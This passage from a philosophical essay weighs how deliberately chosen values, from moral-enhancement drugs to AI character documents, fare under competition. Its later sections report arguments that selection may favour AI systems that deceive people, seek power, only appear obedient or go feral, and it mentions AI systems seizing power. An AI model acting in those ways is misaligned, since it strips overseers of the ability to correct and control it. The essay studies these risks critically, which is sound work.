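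Calling oneself a citizen of the earth may be just as easy as calling oneself an American, but people have fought and died as Americans for two and a half centuries, and the earth has never had an outside rival. The evidence is also limited. In one survey, people who said their group followed Ostrom's principles also tended to say it performed well, but the same people rated both. Two of the article's six authors founded ProSocial World, which promotes these methods, and three others advise it without pay, as the article discloses.

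The method is still attractive because it treats a choice of values as something to test. For example, ten schools could each try a different way of bringing local and migrant children together. But whoever sets the goal has most of the power. Wilson and colleagues want national and religious identities to remain strong as long as people coordinate and police them "with the global good in mind", and a nationalist might reasonably ask who would do the policing.

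The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think such methods are too slow. They argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that humans evolved to care about small groups at a time when nobody could kill more than a few people at once. Technology now lets a few individuals kill millions, and thousands of years of moral teaching have had modest results. Persson and Savulescu therefore want scientists to look for drugs or other biological treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

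The philosopher John Harris objects that doing right has little value if a person can't do wrong, and that people need the "freedom to fall". He also thinks prejudice against outsiders rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who becomes kinder through a drug is no less free than one who was born kind. This seems right if the drug changes what she cares about and leaves her able to think and choose, and Carlsmith makes the same point about Bob. But it doesn't show that anyone may give her the drug without asking.

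The main difficulty is consent, because a voluntary programme would miss the people it was meant for. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. In a world of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If 99 per cent of the population took an effective drug, including 99 per cent of the potential killers, only 80 would be left. But if half of the potential killers refused it, there would be 4,000. Persson and Savulescu recognised this problem in 2008 and suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, like education. Compulsory treatment would go against all the procedural conditions, and that is hard to justify for a drug that doesn't exist.

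The existing candidate drugs are not encouraging. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a common heart drug. Those who took propranolol showed less unconscious racial bias on a computer test, but their stated attitudes didn't change. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that oxytocin, a hormone that some people had hoped would make humans kinder in general, made Dutch men favour other Dutch people. Neither finding is solid enough to support a policy, but the second is a warning that a drug may strengthen affection for the wrong people.

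Parents who use IVF might instead choose embryos with genes linked to tolerance. The effect would be small. If a genetic score explained 1 per cent of the variation in hostility to outsiders, the embryo with the lowest predicted hostility out of ten would on average grow up less hostile than about 54 per cent of people, instead of 50 per cent. If the score explained 10 per cent, the figure would be about 63 per cent. The method's main merit is that such a small effect leaves the child plenty of room to disagree, but it also means that a town could reduce hostility more by starting a football league. Habermas objected that the child could not have agreed to the choice or argued with it, although on Carlsmith's view the parents would be choosing who exists, not altering anyone.

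AI developers choose values more directly, by writing down how they want a system to behave and training it on the result. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill treats this as an important chance to influence the future. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a detailed example. The company explains its reasons to the model and hopes that the model will endorse its values on reflection. But it admits that this endorsement would be weak evidence that the values are right, because training on the document helps to produce it, which is the same problem as with the dictator's loyal subjects. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct it, even when Claude thinks its own ethical judgement is better, so that people can still fix mistakes in the training. These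 precautions are sensible, but they do little to make the decision a shared one or to protect plurality. If a hundred million people ask the same system what to think about the migrants in their town, a few people at one company will have influenced all of those conversations without a vote in any of the towns.

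## Whether chosen values can survive competition

Suppose the town finds a fair way to make its children less hostile to outsiders. If more hostile towns then take its land and customers, few such children may be left in a century. Farming displaced foraging in much the same way. People who choose their values well still have to consider whether those values can survive competition from rivals.

### When competition decides the future

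Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everybody a little disappointed doesn't count, because the parties could have agreed to it. An evolutionary future could still turn out well by luck.

Competition could have this effect in two ways. If technology eventually stops improving, whatever way of life is dominant at that point could stay dominant indefinitely, because no new invention like the steam engine would displace it. Competition can also change what people want, as it did with Alexander's rats, so when people get the power to choose their future, they may choose what competition has led them to want.

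Rich countries seem to have escaped this kind of pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could help them compete. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. The first is that people today are much richer than they need to be to survive. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, incomes will stop growing, and population growth could then use up the surplus. If income stopped rising at 100 times subsistence and the population grew by 0.5 per cent a year, everyone would be back at subsistence in about 920 years.

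His other reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. A custom that takes 500 years to spread won't have time to do so if every 50 years new machines change which customs are advantageous. Once technology slows down, selection will be able to keep up.

### What could prevent it

Assadi thinks people can avoid an evolutionary future only through a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Alexander's fish farmers could use any of these. A government could order every farm to run a filter, or the farmers could make an agreement and enforce it themselves. Each farmer could also wall off his part of the lake to keep out other farms' waste.

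A *world government* could form by consent or by conquest. International bodies today rely mostly on offering and withholding benefits. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power but refuses help to those it believes are building weapons. Conquest would require one country to pull far ahead of the rest. During the industrial revolution, Britain grew from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent of the world's economy. Similar growth by a country that already had 15 per cent, as the United States and China each roughly do, might leave it with nearly all of the world's economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would also have to last. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that survived for a million years would cover a thousandth of that time.

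*Coordination* can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved one place along each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Countries find it harder to coordinate when they can't trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting. The favoured country is now stronger and can demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, and another that rivals jointly build machines to enforce it. But someone could rig the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that looked trustworthy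 but secretly miscounted nuclear warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

*A strong defensive advantage* would let people ignore their rivals. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until nothing can travel between them, and anyone living in one group will be safe from rivals in the others.

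### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

He doesn't recommend any figures. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should think that an evolutionary future has at least a 21 per cent chance of happening (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21). The second and third probabilities are conditional because the failures may be correlated. A world whose countries are too suspicious to form a government may also be too suspicious to keep agreements, so 0.6 has to be the estimate for that kind of world.

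The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. On that assumption, the chance of such a future is at least 21 per cent, and could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But competition might happen to favour what people would have chosen. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this when all three conditions are absent, the product falls to about 17 per cent, and 21 per cent is no longer a lower bound.

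The 21 per cent figure also applies only if humanity survives and stays in control long enough for competition to shape the future. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people die out or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first, Assadi would multiply it by 0.9, which gives about 19 per cent.

Assadi's main point is that only a very confident person can dismiss the possibility. Someone could get the bound below 1 per cent by being 80 per cent sure that each of the three conditions will hold, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.008. They would then be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one condition will hold, though 80 per cent for each sounds only moderately optimistic. They would also have to be 80 per cent sure that countries will coordinate even if they have already failed to form a government.

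### How competition wears values away

A value can disappear without anyone attacking the people who hold it or arguing against it, if it slightly slows their growth. Suppose half the settlers on a new frontier spend 1 per cent of their resources on music and the rest on founding more settlements, while the other half spend everything on founding settlements. If each group's settlements multiply in proportion to what it invests in them, the music lovers fall from 50 per cent of the population to 27 per cent after 100 generations and to less than 1 per cent after 500.

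In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers where competition might lead if people could run their minds as software and copy them. A mind that enjoys its work and never rests would earn more and could pay for more copies. He suggests that humour, music and art may have evolved partly as displays of health and intelligence, since only a fit person has energy to spare for dancing. An employer who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need such displays. Bostrom also imagines minds handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a very advanced society contains nobody who is conscious. He offers these as possibilities, not forecasts. His remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democracy or a dictatorship.

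Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a similar process among space colonists. The colonists at the frontier are descended from those who left each place soonest and travelled fastest, while anyone who stopped to build a comfortable home fell behind. So the leading colonists may use most of what they find to launch the next ships, even if all of them would have preferred to go more slowly.

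Carlsmith pointed out in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, that this combines two problems. If all the colonists dislike the waste, they have a reason to agree to slow down. But some might want nothing except growth. Carlsmith called them "locusts", a label he came to regret. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even paperclips, would welcome a treaty against this, but a locust would have no reason to sign it. Coordination therefore can't solve the problem unless the other colonists prevent locusts from arising or contain them by force.

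It isn't obvious how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent, since they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems. Carlsmith notes that if any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world might contain a great deal of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain kindness to the weak. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, but he thinks it could plausibly be very bad, so nobody should just let it happen.

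Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, uses the term *value erosion* for the risk that competition permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. This could happen even if the future still has some value. Assadi points out that today's world contains many good things, although competition did much to shape it. But if fitness and goodness are only partly correlated, and the best possible future is far better than a fairly good one, competition could still deprive people of most of the good they might have had.

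### Competing now and spending later

The music lovers on the frontier lose because they spend resources on music while still competing. If they put off their concerts until the competition is over, they can grow as fast as anyone else and will still have half of everything. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued along these lines in 2012. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the idea more generally. In its example, unfriendly AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 equal groups, each copying whatever strategy the AI systems used to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI systems, so humans would keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

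If this is right, competition selects for patience and skill, and people with those traits can want almost anything. But the argument holds only under certain conditions.

Competition has to end at some point for the music lovers to hold even their first concert, because they can't spare the resources while they have dangerous rivals. They need one of the three conditions in Assadi's model: a strong defensive advantage, a reliable treaty or a government that protects them. Copying the winners' strategy doesn't replace these conditions, but it helps people hold out until one of them is met.

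The music lovers also have to keep loving music. If 1 per cent of each generation stops caring about it, fewer than 1 per cent of their descendants will care after 500 generations, which is as bad as playing music all along. People who save for decades to travel sometimes find they have come to prefer saving. Assadi thinks advanced AI systems could keep their goals better than people do, because they can correct errors in their records and go back to an earlier version if their goals drift. But checking that one's successors want the right things takes effort, and those who don't mind what their successors want can skip the checks and expand faster.

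Some values rule out the winning strategy. A country that refuses to lie or torture can't fully copy one that does both. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can't win by methods that cause a lot of it without defeating her own purpose. People who love their children have to protect them, and a ruthless enemy can threaten those children.

The argument applies only to people who care about the distant future, because others have no reason to wait. Christiano replies that this causes a one-time loss when the others drop out, and that the rest of the argument still holds because those who remain can keep their share. But the loss is enormous if 90 per cent of people drop out.

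Carlsmith admits that a critic can make almost any value lose by inventing the right opponent. The locust is a hypothetical opponent, and a value's prospects depend on which rivals are likely to arise.

Copying the winners probably works well for someone whose goals can wait, such as building monuments or filling a galaxy with happy people, but it works badly for values that people have to act on at a particular time. A father can't postpone bedtime stories until after the war, because his daughter will be grown up by then. The town is even worse off, because if it copies its neighbours' hostility in order to beat them, it gives up what it was trying to protect.

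### Whether competition produces decent values by itself

Perhaps the town has less to fear, because competition often rewards cooperation. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament in which pairs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. The winner, Tit for Tat, was a simple form of reciprocal altruism. It cooperated first and then copied its partner's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries.

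Competition among living things has also produced parental love and a sense of fairness, and firms compete partly by pleasing their customers. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went much further and believed that evolution was leading towards a union of minds in love. A more modest optimist could say that towns that welcome outsiders gain trade, ideas and workers, and so may outgrow towns that don't.

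These examples mostly involve beings of similar power. Suppose two equally strong villages both want a valley worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 30 in a fight. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 30 = 20 from fighting, and both would rather share. Now suppose that one village has a 99% chance of winning and would suffer losses of only 1. It can expect 99 − 1 = 98 from fighting, so it will accept no deal that leaves the other village with more than 2.

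Hume saw the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently, but that justice wouldn't strictly apply to them. Humans cooperate with each other on an enormous scale and still keep billions of hens in cages.

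The strong might still protect the weak as insurance, because they could become weak themselves, but this reason lasts only while positions can change. Competition may therefore keep the town friendly towards traders and skilled migrants, who have something to offer or could go elsewhere. It gives the town much less reason to be kind to refugees who have nothing to offer and cannot go elsewhere.

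### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applies these arguments to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems will vary, that people will copy the successful ones, and that systems good at getting themselves copied will spread. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets its systems act alone, so companies will be under pressure to hand over control. He expects this selection to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

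Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process is more like the domestication of animals than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and AI companies can likewise favour obedient systems, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, that is, reproduced and competed without human supervision. The dispute is therefore largely about whether humans will keep control of the selection. Even if they do, they can select only for traits they notice, and a system that only appears obedient may sell as well as one that really is obedient.

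In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Societies have had to serve people's interests to some extent because they depended on people to work, fight and pay taxes. Culture also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. If AI systems come to produce and pass on most stories, arguments and fashions, ideas could spread widely without benefiting people. People might still own the systems and be able to overrule them, but they would be under pressure not to intervene if their rivals' systems moved faster.

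### The price of prevention

Putting somebody in charge of the whole world, the most obvious way to protect chosen values, could be worse than an evolutionary future. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. East Germans could see on West German television that other people lived better. People under a world government would have no other country to compare theirs with or flee to, and their rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

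Suppose a plan for world government would cut the chance of an evolutionary future from 21 to 11 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of lasting global tyranny. The plan is worth adopting only if the tyranny would be less than twice as bad as the evolutionary future. Nobody knows whether it would be, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

A world government might not keep the values it was set up to protect. Hanson expects organisations without competitors to rot, as old firms and software often do, and a single world culture would also be prone to cultural drift.

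There is also reason to doubt that any plan would work. Assadi measures the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce the risk. The people most worried about value erosion tend to think that competition shapes history more than decisions do. If they are right, their own decisions probably won't reduce the risk much.

Narrower measures would be safer. Assadi thinks coordination among many countries may be more promising than world government, and it would at least leave people somewhere to flee to. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require people to prevent some kinds of competition, especially from agents that want only to grow. A ban on creating such agents wouldn't override the will of any existing agent of that kind, just as choosing to create Bob instead of Alice doesn't wrong Alice. But somebody would have to watch everyone capable of creating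 one, which would be tolerable if only three large laboratories could do it but very intrusive if anyone with a home computer could.

### Whether a choice has to last

A choice of values can be worth making even if competition will eventually undo it, because people benefit while it lasts. A doctor who cures a 70-year-old hasn't wasted her time if the patient dies at 90. The people Britain freed in the 1830s would have gained from abolition even if slavery had returned a century later.

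Choosing a value that can't last is harder to justify if the attempt harms the people who have to live by it. Suppose a town brings up its children to trust everyone, and a hostile neighbour then enslaves them. Even if trust is good, the parents should have asked whether their children could live safely by it among their actual neighbours. Perhaps they should have taught them to trust strangers but also to keep a militia. Protecting a value by ever harsher methods would also be hard to justify, because a town that jails its critics to keep its children tolerant has already given up much of the tolerance it wanted.

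Competition also sometimes allows more than one outcome. A country has no competitive reason to prefer driving on the left to driving on the right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side. Similarly, several different sets of values may be able to survive competition, and whichever one a society adopts first may last because each member does best by following what the others follow. A founder can then have a lasting influence by choosing among them.

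Deliberate choice can even be easier to accept if the chosen values are impermanent, because the choosers then lack the power over later generations that Lewis feared. If the town's lessons fade unless each generation decides to teach them again, the founders can't rule their great-grandchildren, who can drop a lesson that turns out to be wrong. The town might reasonably ask for enough protection from its neighbours to keep making that decision itself, without asking for a guarantee that its descendants will always decide the same way.
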